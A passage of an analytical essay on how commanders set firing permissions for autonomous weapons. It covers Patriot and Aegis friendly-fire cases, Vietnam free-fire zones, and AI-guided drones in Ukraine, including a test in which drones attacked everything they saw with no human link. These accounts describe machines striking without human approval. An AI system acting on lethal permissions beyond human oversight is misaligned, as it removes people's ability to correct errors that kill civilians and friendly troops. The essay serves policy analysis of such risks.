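Press accounts can make the arrangement sound more permissive. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes three drones that independently decided when to strike a Russian position, but also says that the operator orders them to attack "once the target is located". The operator could be giving that order after seeing the target, or in advance for whatever the drones find, which would be a much wider permission. The Decoder's account supports the first reading.

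Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that one operator could control 20 or more drones, but that operators control fewer in practice. He blames the work of preparing each drone on the ground more than the software. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Ukraine has not used true swarms on any meaningful scale and prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform". A Swarmer crew has three people and three drones, well below the limits that the span-of-control formula usually gives, so its combat record is little evidence of whether one person could supervise 25.

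Larger groups also raise the problem of agreeing on the permission. Before a drone swarm acted in a 2026 British Army experiment, three countries had to agree on common rules for what it could do. The Army's *Strength in swarms* calls this a key part of the trial.

### Patriot in 2003

Air and missile defence provides the longest combat record of people supervising weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Its best-documented failures involve friendly aircraft.

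In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system queried the aircraft electronically and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. It fired, as the rules of engagement for self-defence allowed, and killed both airmen.

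The British inquiry found a long list of causes, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises:

- **Classification:** the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- **Identification:** the Tornado's equipment for answering the query had a fault, probably a power failure, which its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.
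- **Communications:** the battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.
- **Training:** crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They practised against generic threats and had little preparation for false alarms.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not know this. All the evidence on their screen indicated a missile, and if it had been real, waiting might have killed them. Whoever set the criteria, long before the Tornado took off, could most easily have prevented the attack.

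Two days later another Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts that the jet fired on a Patriot radar. In early April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported the military's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, so having more people involved did not help. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* adds that the system was in automatic mode, so when the crew followed an order to bring its launchers to ready, the Patriot fired by itself. An order to get ready can therefore have the same effect as permission to fire if the crew doesn't realise the system is in automatic mode.

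Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since the coalition controlled the sky and nearly every aircraft in it was American or British. If the system could not tell a plane from a missile, he said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, it needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". Under the threshold model, so few Iraqi aircraft were flying that crews needed strong evidence before treating any aircraft as hostile. His argument is harder to apply to missile warnings, because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles and the crews who fired on aircraft believed they were shooting at missiles.

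### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter coming to attack. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified it as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

According to the Navy's inquiry, the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Aegis had the right measurements, but its large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to work that out by comparing altitude readings over time, in the middle of a gun battle.

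More scepticism about the computer might have saved the Tornado, while more confidence in its data might have saved the airliner, so it is difficult to give crews a simple rule about trust. Both crews would have benefited from seeing the evidence behind a classification. A label such as "anti-radiation missile" gives an operator little to question, but a display showing "descending, no identification reply, unencrypted codes not loaded" gives a reason to hesitate, if there is time to read it.

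### The Gettysburg and later cases

A similar mistake happened in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, despite better equipment and decades of experience. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, misidentified two American F/A-18 Super Hornets as anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni group that was attacking the strike group of the carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser fired at both jets as they returned to the carrier. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

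The Navy published its investigation a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the system for recognising friendly aircraft was not working and that the people on watch did not know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed repeatedly. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

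Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and had tagged the two jets as "unknown". After the shooting started, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The Gettysburg had launched both missiles within about a minute, so a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet. It would still have protected others, including a third Super Hornet that the ship had targeted but not fired on.

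The investigation held the ship's captain responsible and found that the information he had did not justify the decision to shoot. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion as causes but does not mention the faulty equipment. However, Navy officials told reporters that the identification problem also affected other ships, and that the service had spent over $55 million since the incident fixing faults in Aegis.

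Two cases from 2026 have no published inquiry. In March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have fired the missiles. On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East after Iranian drone and missile attacks. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the pilot ejected and was in good condition, and that the investigation is still open. The Pentagon has since replaced "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

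### Narrower permissions or better crews

This record may show that people cannot reliably supervise individual shots under time pressure, so the permission must be narrow enough to be safe without them. The Tornado shootdown is the best evidence for this. The crew that shot it down was fully trained, followed its rules, and had a minute to find a mistake that its display did not reveal. Narrower criteria could have saved the aircraft regardless of who was on duty. On the Gettysburg, a warning came over the radio and someone had the authority to order a ceasefire, but minutes passed without an order.

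The opposing view is that trained crews with good displays can supervise these weapons, and that the failures came from poor training and design. The inquiries give this view a good deal of support, since they found missing codes, broken identification equipment and crews with too little practice. The failures are also few compared with the amount of fighting. By December 2024 the Houthis had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success" despite the shootdowns. Narrow criteria may also let through a real missile that falls outside them.

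This second view explains the accidents better, but its remedies have to be in place before the fighting starts. The Patriot crew could not obtain missing codes or learn to recognise false alarms in the minute it had. Wars often begin with equipment still in transit and units that have hardly trained together. Commanders therefore have to set permissions for the crew and equipment they have at the time, and keep those permissions narrow until both improve.

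An officer who cannot examine each shot may still have ten minutes to notice that friendly aircraft have stopped answering queries, that unreviewed proposals are piling up, or that the last two attacks hit the wrong vehicles. She can then tighten the permission for the whole force. But she needs equipment that reports its own faults. A rule requiring voice confirmation whenever the identification system failed might have saved the Super Hornet, but the Gettysburg's watch did not know that the system had failed.

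## Permission to attack anything that moves in an area

A commander who permits attacks on anything that moves in an area decides where the force may attack and, usually, for how long. No person or machine checks whether a particular person or vehicle there is an enemy, as weapons tight requires, or a friend, as weapons free requires, so only the boundary and any time limit protect people who are not fighters.

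Commanders have mostly given permission to attack anything that moves in an area when they believed everyone there was hostile. Even if that belief is correct when the boundary is set, it may be wrong an hour later if a family returns for its belongings.

### Movement and recognition

People use "anything that moves" for two different orders. A movement order permits attacks on whatever moves, while a recognition order permits attacks on whatever the software recognises as a person or vehicle, moving or not.

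A motion detector may compare one camera image with the next, or measure how an object's speed shifts the frequency of a radar echo. The whole scene appears to move when viewed from a flying drone, so the software has to subtract the drone's own motion first, and an error in that step can make it register a still bush as moving. Recognition software instead compares each object with the target profile of a person or a vehicle.

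| In the area | Does a movement order permit an attack? | Does a recognition order permit an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier sitting still in a trench | No | Yes |
| A farmer walking to a field | Yes | Yes |
| An unconscious casualty | No | Yes |
| Medics carrying a stretcher | Yes | Yes |
| A parked ambulance | No | Yes |
| A cow | Yes | No |

Limiting attacks to recognized people and vehicles saves munitions that the force would otherwise waste on animals and swaying branches. It does little to protect civilians, because farmers and buses are still targets. It also exposes people who are lying still, including the unconscious, whom an order to attack "anything that moves" would spare. The change therefore makes the order more dangerous for the wounded, even though the commander may think it is tighter.

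Movement is poor evidence of hostility. Soldiers who know drones are overhead learn to keep still, while civilians have to go out for water. Suppose an area holds 900 soldiers and 100 civilians, and that within an hour a tenth of the soldiers and nine-tenths of the civilians move in the open. Permission to attack anything that moves would then expose 90 soldiers and 90 civilians to attack, even though civilians are only a tenth of the people in the area.

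An approaching weapon can also make people move. *Enter the killer robots*, Kramer's 2026 New York Times profile of Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, describes the country's library of more than five million annotated battlefield videos, some showing people running or hiding as armed drones close in. A civilian would run too, yet in Vietnam some American units treated running as a reason to shoot.

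### Free-fire zones in Vietnam

In 1965, US forces began using free-fire zones, where aircraft and artillery could fire freely once the South Vietnamese province chief had agreed. Province chiefs routinely agreed, according to Porter's *My Lai Probe Hid Policy That Led to Massacre*. The American command later renamed the zones "specified strike zones".

The zones were a response to the difficulty of telling guerrillas from civilians. Simons, who covered the war for the Associated Press, recalls in *Free Fire Zones* that many villages sheltered Viet Cong guerrillas, some willingly and others because they were forced to, and that American troops seldom knew which side a village was on. The guerrillas often wore the same black cotton clothes as the peasants. The authorities warned everybody to leave so that troops could treat anyone who stayed as an enemy, instead of having to judge each person.

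Many civilians stayed. Simons describes leaflets that illiterate peasants could not read and hurried evacuations that left large numbers of people behind. *Free fire situation set stage for abuses* (Toledo Blade, 2003) recounts how villagers in the Song Ve valley refused an order to leave, and the US Army declared the whole basin a free-fire zone. A person who remained might have been a guerrilla, or might have been ill, unable to read, or unwilling to abandon the family's land.

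Veterans still argue about what the rules allowed. Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone* (2013), on a veterans' website, calls the idea that troops could "kill anything that moved" a misrepresentation of the rules of engagement. The Toledo Blade partly supports this, reporting that on paper, troops could open fire without approval only after coming under attack, and only at military targets.

Senior commanders gave a different impression. In their directive on limiting civilian casualties, a copy of which Porter found in an army archive, they told planners to keep the zones away from populated areas, "except those in accepted VC bases". General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, wrote in his memoirs that anyone who stayed in a zone "had to be considered an enemy combatant". Charlie Company may be right about the written rules of engagement, but many soldiers were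 under a broader order.

At least eight officers with authority over Tiger Force, a platoon of the 101st Airborne Division, swore to army investigators that free-fire zones gave the men the right to kill anything that moved. Of the 30 war-crime cases the army investigated, 19 came from free-fire zones. Near Chu Lai in 1967, the platoon killed six unarmed people, two of them children.

A machine would retain any written conditions programmed into it. But a hurried staff might leave out "after coming under attack" and "only at military targets" from the start, because both are much harder to program than a boundary.

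The best-documented large operation is Speedy Express, which the US Ninth Infantry Division carried out in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. *A My Lai a Month* (Turse, 2008) reconstructs it from declassified files and interviews. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans, but it captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 people it reported killing.

A sergeant who had taken part wrote to Westmoreland that his unit's policy was to shoot anyone who ran. Helicopters would hover over a man in a field until he panicked and ran, and then the crew would shoot him, so the crews caused the behaviour they treated as evidence. John Paul Vann, who ran the American pacification effort in the delta, went on some of the night flights. According to his deputy, troops with early night-vision devices fired at any people, houses or water buffalo they could see.

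Colonel Ira Hunt, the division's chief of staff, denied that pressure for a high body count had led to mass killings of civilians. The shortage of captured weapons doesn't prove that the dead were civilians, since guerrillas can hide or lose their weapons. The sergeant wrote that units routinely reported missing weapons as destroyed or dropped in a canal, even in the season when many canals were dry. Other veterans of the division confirmed much of his account to Turse. In 1972, Newsweek put the civilian dead at as many as 5,000, according to NZPA-Reuter's *MEKONG TOLL*. If the division counted all of them as enemies, they would make up nearly half of its body count.

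No one could find such mistakes in the division's own figures. Jeffrey Record, an adviser in the delta, watched helicopters fire on a herd of water buffalo and the six or seven children tending it. He wrote that the official count of dead Viet Cong included both the children and the buffalo. If a drone force logs every strike as "target destroyed", its commander will learn just as little about its errors.

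### How the civilian share sets the error rate

Louis Janowski, another adviser in the delta, flew on helicopter missions there and evacuated many of the people wounded in them. In an internal report in 1970, he wrote that if 8 per cent of the people in an area were Viet Cong, so were about 8 per cent of the people the Americans killed there. If a force attacks people without regard to who they are, the share of its attacks that hit civilians will roughly equal the share of civilians among the people it meets, however accurately it shoots.

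Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people are moving in an area and the force has enough munitions to attack them all. It could instead use a classifier, software that sorts fighters from civilians, and suppose this correctly identifies 95 per cent of each group.

| | Area that is mostly fighters | Area that is mostly civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 950 | 100 |
| Civilians | 50 | 900 |
| **Wrong attacks if it attacks all movement** | **5%** | **90%** |
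| Fighters it attacks with the classifier | 902.5 | 95 |
| Civilians it attacks with the classifier | 2.5 | 45 |
| **Wrong attacks with the classifier** | **0.3%** | **32%** |

The last row divides the number of civilians attacked by the total number of people attacked, giving 2.5/905 in one area and 45/140 in the other. With the same software, the proportion of wrong attacks is more than 100 times higher in the area where most people are civilians. To bring that proportion down to 5 per cent there, while still recognising 95 per cent of fighters, the software would have to mistake no more than one civilian in 180 for a fighter. Even the original 95 per cent accuracy would be very hard to achieve where fighters dress like farmers.

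Without a classifier, the force in effect treats everyone in an area as equally likely to be hostile, with a probability of 0.95 in one area and 0.1 in the other. In the cost-threshold model, the commander has made a single decision for all 1,000 people.

Warnings can greatly reduce the number of civilians in danger, but those who stay may still make up a large share of the people in the area. If 90 per cent of the 900 civilians leave and all 100 fighters stay, the remaining 90 civilians are 47 per cent of the people there. Using the classifier as well would reduce wrong attacks to about 4.5 per cent of all attacks. The people who cannot leave are likely to include the old, the sick and their carers.

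The table also treats every fighter as a lawful target, but some will be medics, wounded or surrendering, and the law protects them. Movement alone can't distinguish them from other fighters, since a wounded man may crawl, a stretcher party may hurry, and a surrendering soldier may walk towards the enemy.

Suppose 60 of the 950 fighters in the first area are wounded, surrendering or medics. If the force attacks everything that moves, 110 of its 1,000 attacks are wrong, or 11 per cent instead of 5. The classifier now helps much less, because these 60 people wear the same uniforms as the other fighters and it will classify about 57 of them as fighters. With the classifier, the proportion of wrong attacks rises from 0.3 to 6.6 per cent. Removing every civilian from the area would barely change that figure.

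### Mines and sentry guns

Armies have long used weapons that attack whoever enters an area. A soldier who lays a mine chooses where it goes and what sets it off, but not who will be hit. An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or pulls a tripwire. An anti-vehicle mine usually needs a heavier load, but a loaded bus may be heavy enough.

A traditional mine also has no expiry time. It can kill a farmer decades after the army that laid it has left, and most recorded mine casualties today are civilians. Some mines partly solve this problem by destroying themselves after a set period, which on some American types is four hours, 48 hours or 15 days.

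A drone's battery similarly limits how long its permission lasts, usually to less than an hour for a small quadcopter. But a mine stays in place, so a fence and a sign can keep people away, whereas a drone moves around searching for people. A 100-metre error in a drone's boundary settings can send it into a village, while the same error in a minefield record may endanger nobody if no one walks there.

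Sentry guns monitor a strip of ground rather than being triggered by touch. In 2010 South Korea began trials of the SGR-A1, a sentry gun made by a Samsung company, in the Demilitarized Zone that separates it from North Korea. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to be near that border, so the gun's designers could treat a detected person as a probable intruder. Some early descriptions mention an automatic mode in which the gun could fire by itself, but the manufacturer said a human had to give the order to fire. There is no well-documented case of it shooting anyone without that order.

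Israel installed remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza fence at about the same time. Sensors alert soldiers in a control room, who check the camera feed and fire the guns. Israeli officers discussed automating more of this sequence, but published accounts of the guns in use describe a human firing them.

Human confirmation still has some value under a wide order. Unlike a motion trigger, a soldier told to treat anyone near the fence as a threat can see that the person is a child or is carrying a hoe, and hold her fire.

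### The test near Bakhmut

At a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed what may be the first use of modern drones under such an order. New Scientist published his account.

Kokhanovskyy said a Ukrainian unit launched ten of his "Terminator" quadcopters in 2024 towards the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres, which took about ten minutes according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, and then switched to onboard AI, which searched for targets and attacked them. The unit had no video and no link it could use to stop them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The unit later sent piloted drones over the area, and he said the result was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

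The evidence is thin. Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology, was not at the test, as Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* points out. Nobody recorded the attacks, so the unit inferred the kills from what its piloted drones found afterwards, on a front where artillery and other drones were also killing people. The Ukrainian military did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test, according to Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers have died in a fully automatic attack.

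He also has a stake in the subject. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, which for now need a human at the last step. But he admitted to something the rules appear to forbid and described a modest result, so his story does not read like ordinary advertising.

Ten drones apparently hit about three targets. The others may have found nothing, crashed, missed, or struck something the piloted drones did not see. Kokhanovskyy said his side never used the mode more widely. One academic inferred from this that the test had shown humans were more effective, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. That is possible, but the government's rules would also explain the limited use.

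The order was probably closer to "any person or vehicle" than to the maker's description, "anything that moves", because the software searched for targets and the truck may have been parked. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently. This is not a strong objection to Kokhanovskyy's account, because he did not claim that his drones could pick out Russian soldiers. A drone that attacks everyone it detects does not need to identify them, so the most permissive order is one of the easiest to automate.

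The follow-up flights also make it unclear whether the test needed full autonomy. If piloted drones could send back video from the same area soon afterwards, a person might have been able to approve the attacks. But jamming can change within minutes, and the unit may have wanted to see how the drones would perform without a link.

Sources at the press event said that the Ukrainian government bars AI from the final stage of attacking a target. This cannot cover all AI, since both sides use machine vision at scale to lock on to a target in the last part of a flight, after an operator has chosen it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports this use. UNITED24 Media's version of the rule makes more sense, because it requires humans to verify targets in the final stages. But the same UNITED24 Media article reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying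 autonomous weapons.

Fedorov's public statements are also hard to reconcile with a strict rule. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's AI-powered mother drone sees first combat use, minister says* reported that in May 2025 he announced a carrier aircraft that releases two small strike drones and said AI "independently identifies and selects targets" for them. By August 2026, according to Meduza, he had also said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. There are no reports of deaths from those tests. The rule may allow exceptions for trials or for attacks on equipment, or units may not always follow it.

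### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have had a narrower order, in which people chose the petrol station and software chose the object to hit there, probably a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building next to the station and exploded before reaching its target, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

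Ukrainian investigators had reason to think that no one was steering the drone. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that the missing antennas would not prove that software chose the target, because a drone can also follow a preprogrammed route.

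The onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, was better evidence. It is a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars, and the Russians had not encrypted it. Investigators found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course without satellite navigation. They also found code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but says it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot track what resellers do with it.

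The Times reporters saw two similar drones that had failed to explode, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that, if the findings hold up, the attack was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

This order comes closest to permission to attack a listed class of target inside a marked area. It was not permission to attack anything that moves, because propane tanks are stationary. The drone hit the building on its way to the target, so the recognition software may have worked as its designers intended. If the drone had reached the target, people might still have died, because exploding propane tanks can kill anyone nearby.

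Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended these deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is accurate, but it makes the deaths sound less foreseeable than they were. Anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city can expect people to be there, even without knowing who they are.

In the attack near Bakhmut, the target description was extremely broad, but the unit aimed at a front line, and the only known victims were soldiers. The attack in Zaporizhzhia used a narrow description in a city, and all three people killed were civilians. Two incidents prove little, but they are consistent with the arithmetic, in which the choice of area can matter more than the quality of the software.

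### The case for area-wide permission

Supporters of such orders would limit them to places that civilians have left. In Ukraine, drones threaten any soldier or vehicle that moves in the kill zone, a strip several miles wide along the front. Smith observes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the more safely a commander can assume that anyone moving there is hostile, the easier it becomes to let machines select their targets. If only 0.5 per cent of the people moving there were civilians, attacking all movement would be wrong in that share of cases, not counting attacks on medics or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

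They can also argue that an army that wants to stop movement across such a strip may otherwise shell it, and shelling does not distinguish soldiers from civilians either. A small drone carries less explosive than a heavy shell and strikes one object, so it may do less damage nearby. A force can also warn people to leave, and civilians near an established front line have more reason to expect an attack than villagers in the Mekong Delta had.

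According to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, Fedorov also wants machines to take over as much of the fighting as possible, and a "robotized front line" would keep troops farther from danger. He expects that eventually there will be no people in the kill zone, only machines fighting one another. An order to attack anything that moves there would then threaten little except machines. He told Kramer that the risks "are not as high as you think", and his aides added that the technology was mostly identifying military equipment, not soldiers. Ukraine also has a strong reason to be careful, because mistakes on its own territory mostly kill Ukrainians.

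This argument is serious for a country that is short of soldiers and under constant jamming. Still, supporters should not credit autonomy with everything drones have done for the infantry, because most of the safety comes from distance, which piloted drones already provide. Letting the machine choose its targets allows a force to attack when the link fails and reduces the number of pilots it needs. Those gains could save many lives.

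The kill zone also still contains many people. In spring 2026, Fedorov aimed to raise Russian losses from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000. At those rates, wounded men and their rescuers would be among the most common moving objects there. An order to attack only vehicles would prevent many attacks on them, but not attacks on vehicles collecting the wounded.

Some civilians also remain. Crews hang nets over roads along the front and nearby to stop Russian drone pilots from hitting both civilian and military vehicles, according to a photo caption in Suspilne's *Killzone Donbas*. A commander therefore cannot assume that ground is empty just because it is close to the fighting.

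Someone has to check the area before a commander permits attacks on anything that moves in it. The unit near Bakhmut sent its piloted drones after the attack, when it could only use them to count the results. If it had sent them first, it could have checked for civilians and drawn the boundary around ground it had seen. That check would still have been about ten minutes old when the quadcopters arrived, and nobody could have responded to any changes in the meantime because the unit had no link to the quadcopters.

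## When contact is lost, the enemy deceives or both sides automate

A firing permission that fits the situation when a commander gives it may no longer fit when a machine acts on it. The commander can change the order unless jamming has cut the link. Even with a working link, the commander may not realise that the enemy has learned to fool the machine, or may have only seconds to react because the enemy's machines are already firing back.

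### What a drone does when the link fails

Staff decide before launch what a machine will do if it loses contact with its supervisor. This setting is called the lost-link default, and every version of it has a drawback.

| Default | What the drone does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to its base | The enemy can end the mission by jamming |
| Wait | Circles until the link comes back | The drone drains its battery and is easier to shoot down |
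| Stop attacking | Continues along its route and only observes | Targets get away |
| Finish the chosen attack | Homes in on a target that an operator has already marked | Nobody can call it off if a civilian appears in the last seconds |
| Carry on under the last permission | Keeps searching and attacking | Nobody can correct a mistake or respond to a change |

When contact is lost, Ukrainian crews mostly rely on the drone to finish the attack the pilot chose. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes how a pilot selects an object on the screen while the video still works, and the drone keeps flying towards it if the connection drops. The drone usually hits only seconds after the pilot makes that choice.

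Michael Horowitz uses a similar case to defend deciding in advance. He imagines an air-to-air missile that uses its own software to find an enemy aircraft after launch, when communications have failed and nobody can overrule it. A commander has still authorised the attack and an operator has launched the missile, as with today's radar-guided missiles. The comparison works well for a missile that flies for a minute or two, but less well for a drone that searches for two hours, because much more can change in that time.

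### Limits that survive jamming

A veto, a change of orders and a recall all need a message to get through. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) call for supervisors who can intervene immediately and machines with cutoffs that end a mission. Jamming would block the supervisor's intervention, but a cutoff stored on the machine would still work.

An expiry time and a boundary are cutoffs of this kind. A drone can check them with a clock and an estimate of its own position, so they still work when nobody can reach it. No other limit then confines the drone to a time and place that somebody has considered. The target profile also stays in force, but it works only as well as the software recognises objects. A cap on attacks limits how many mistakes one drone can make, but does not make each one less likely.

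Suppose civilians enter an empty area on average once every two hours, at unpredictable times. The probability that some have arrived after t hours is

1 − e^(−t/2)

Suppose the chance that civilians have arrived in the area is 15 per cent after 20 minutes, 63 per cent after two hours and nearly 100 per cent after 12 hours. Suppose also that the commander always notices them, but a recall gets through the jamming only six times in ten. Under a 12-hour permission, the chance that civilians arrive and the recall fails is 40 per cent. Under a 20-minute permission with no recall, the chance that civilians arrive is 15 per cent. The shorter permission gives the drone less time to find a target, so the commander may have to send several drones in turn and check the area before each one.

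A time limit is more dependable than a geographic boundary, because the enemy may jam satellite navigation as well as the radio link. A drone can then find its way by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) points out that Tomahawk missiles already used this technique in the 1980s. But an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians. If its position were off by 1 per cent of the distance flown, it would be two kilometres out on arrival. The staff would have to draw the boundary at least two kilometres inside the area they had checked, or program the drone to stop attacking once it could not determine its position reliably.

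In one test in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the camera of a small attack drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and according to the Kyiv Independent, the drone eventually corrected itself and found the practice target, a car. An armed drone with permission to attack any vehicle could have hit the wrong one in that time.

Cutting a drone's links also does not make its warhead harmless. Kyiv has one jamming system against Shaheds (Russian long-range attack drones) that steer by GPS and another against those that operators control by radio. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, wrote in December 2026 that Russia was therefore hitting the city practically "at random" with drones that guide themselves, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.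 Drone attacks on 2 December killed at least nine people there. Beskrestnov also said that jamming can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them, according to *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (Stanovych, 2026). It is unclear whether the drones were following a lost-link default or had permission to strike anywhere in the city from the start.

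### How often links fail, and what the software can do

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that operators often lose the signal before the drone hits its target. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль*, a summary of a Business Insider report, attributes this to Russian jamming and to the design of the drones. The Hornet, for example, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite. A force may therefore need a lost-link default even if nobody is jamming it.

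Figures are harder to find. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules for drones, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent with his products. These were a seller's preliminary results, and they don't isolate the effect of lost links, because he credited much of the gain to software that keeps track of a target through shadows and trees.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw", and the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Both armies put more effort into drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable. Jamming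 does not affect the cable, so the operator keeps control until the drone hits.

The same month, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries. Ukraine said that when some of the drones lost their signal, they continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. Letting the drones continue without contact was fairly safe there, since the targets were large aircraft parked on military airfields.

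A year later, pilots in Ukraine still flew most drones by hand until the last stretch of the flight, according to Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026). The Khartiia brigade had said in March that its Bumblebee drones could pick out a particular target from a stored database and work without a pilot under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). In June, Beskrestnov said that software that chose its own target was in early combat testing on both sides, tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reported. By October he was describing dozens of Russian Molniya-type drones a day near Zaporizhzhia that could navigate by landmarks and identify targets themselves, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*.

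The mid-2025 finding is therefore out of date, though the change may be smaller than it sounds. In May 2025, Russia was reportedly already launching 30 to 50 drones a day that could select targets without an operator's approval, in trials across several parts of the front. Also, much of the later evidence comes from Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian official.

The software has improved less at telling people apart. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told the Kyiv Independent in late 2025 that it could tell a tank from a person, but that nobody had solved the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian. The same article reports that Ukraine does not intend to let its long-range drones choose targets any time soon, because they spend so much time over Russian cities. Autonomous targeting would be most useful on those drones, because they are out of radio range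 for most of the flight.

### When the enemy learns the target profile

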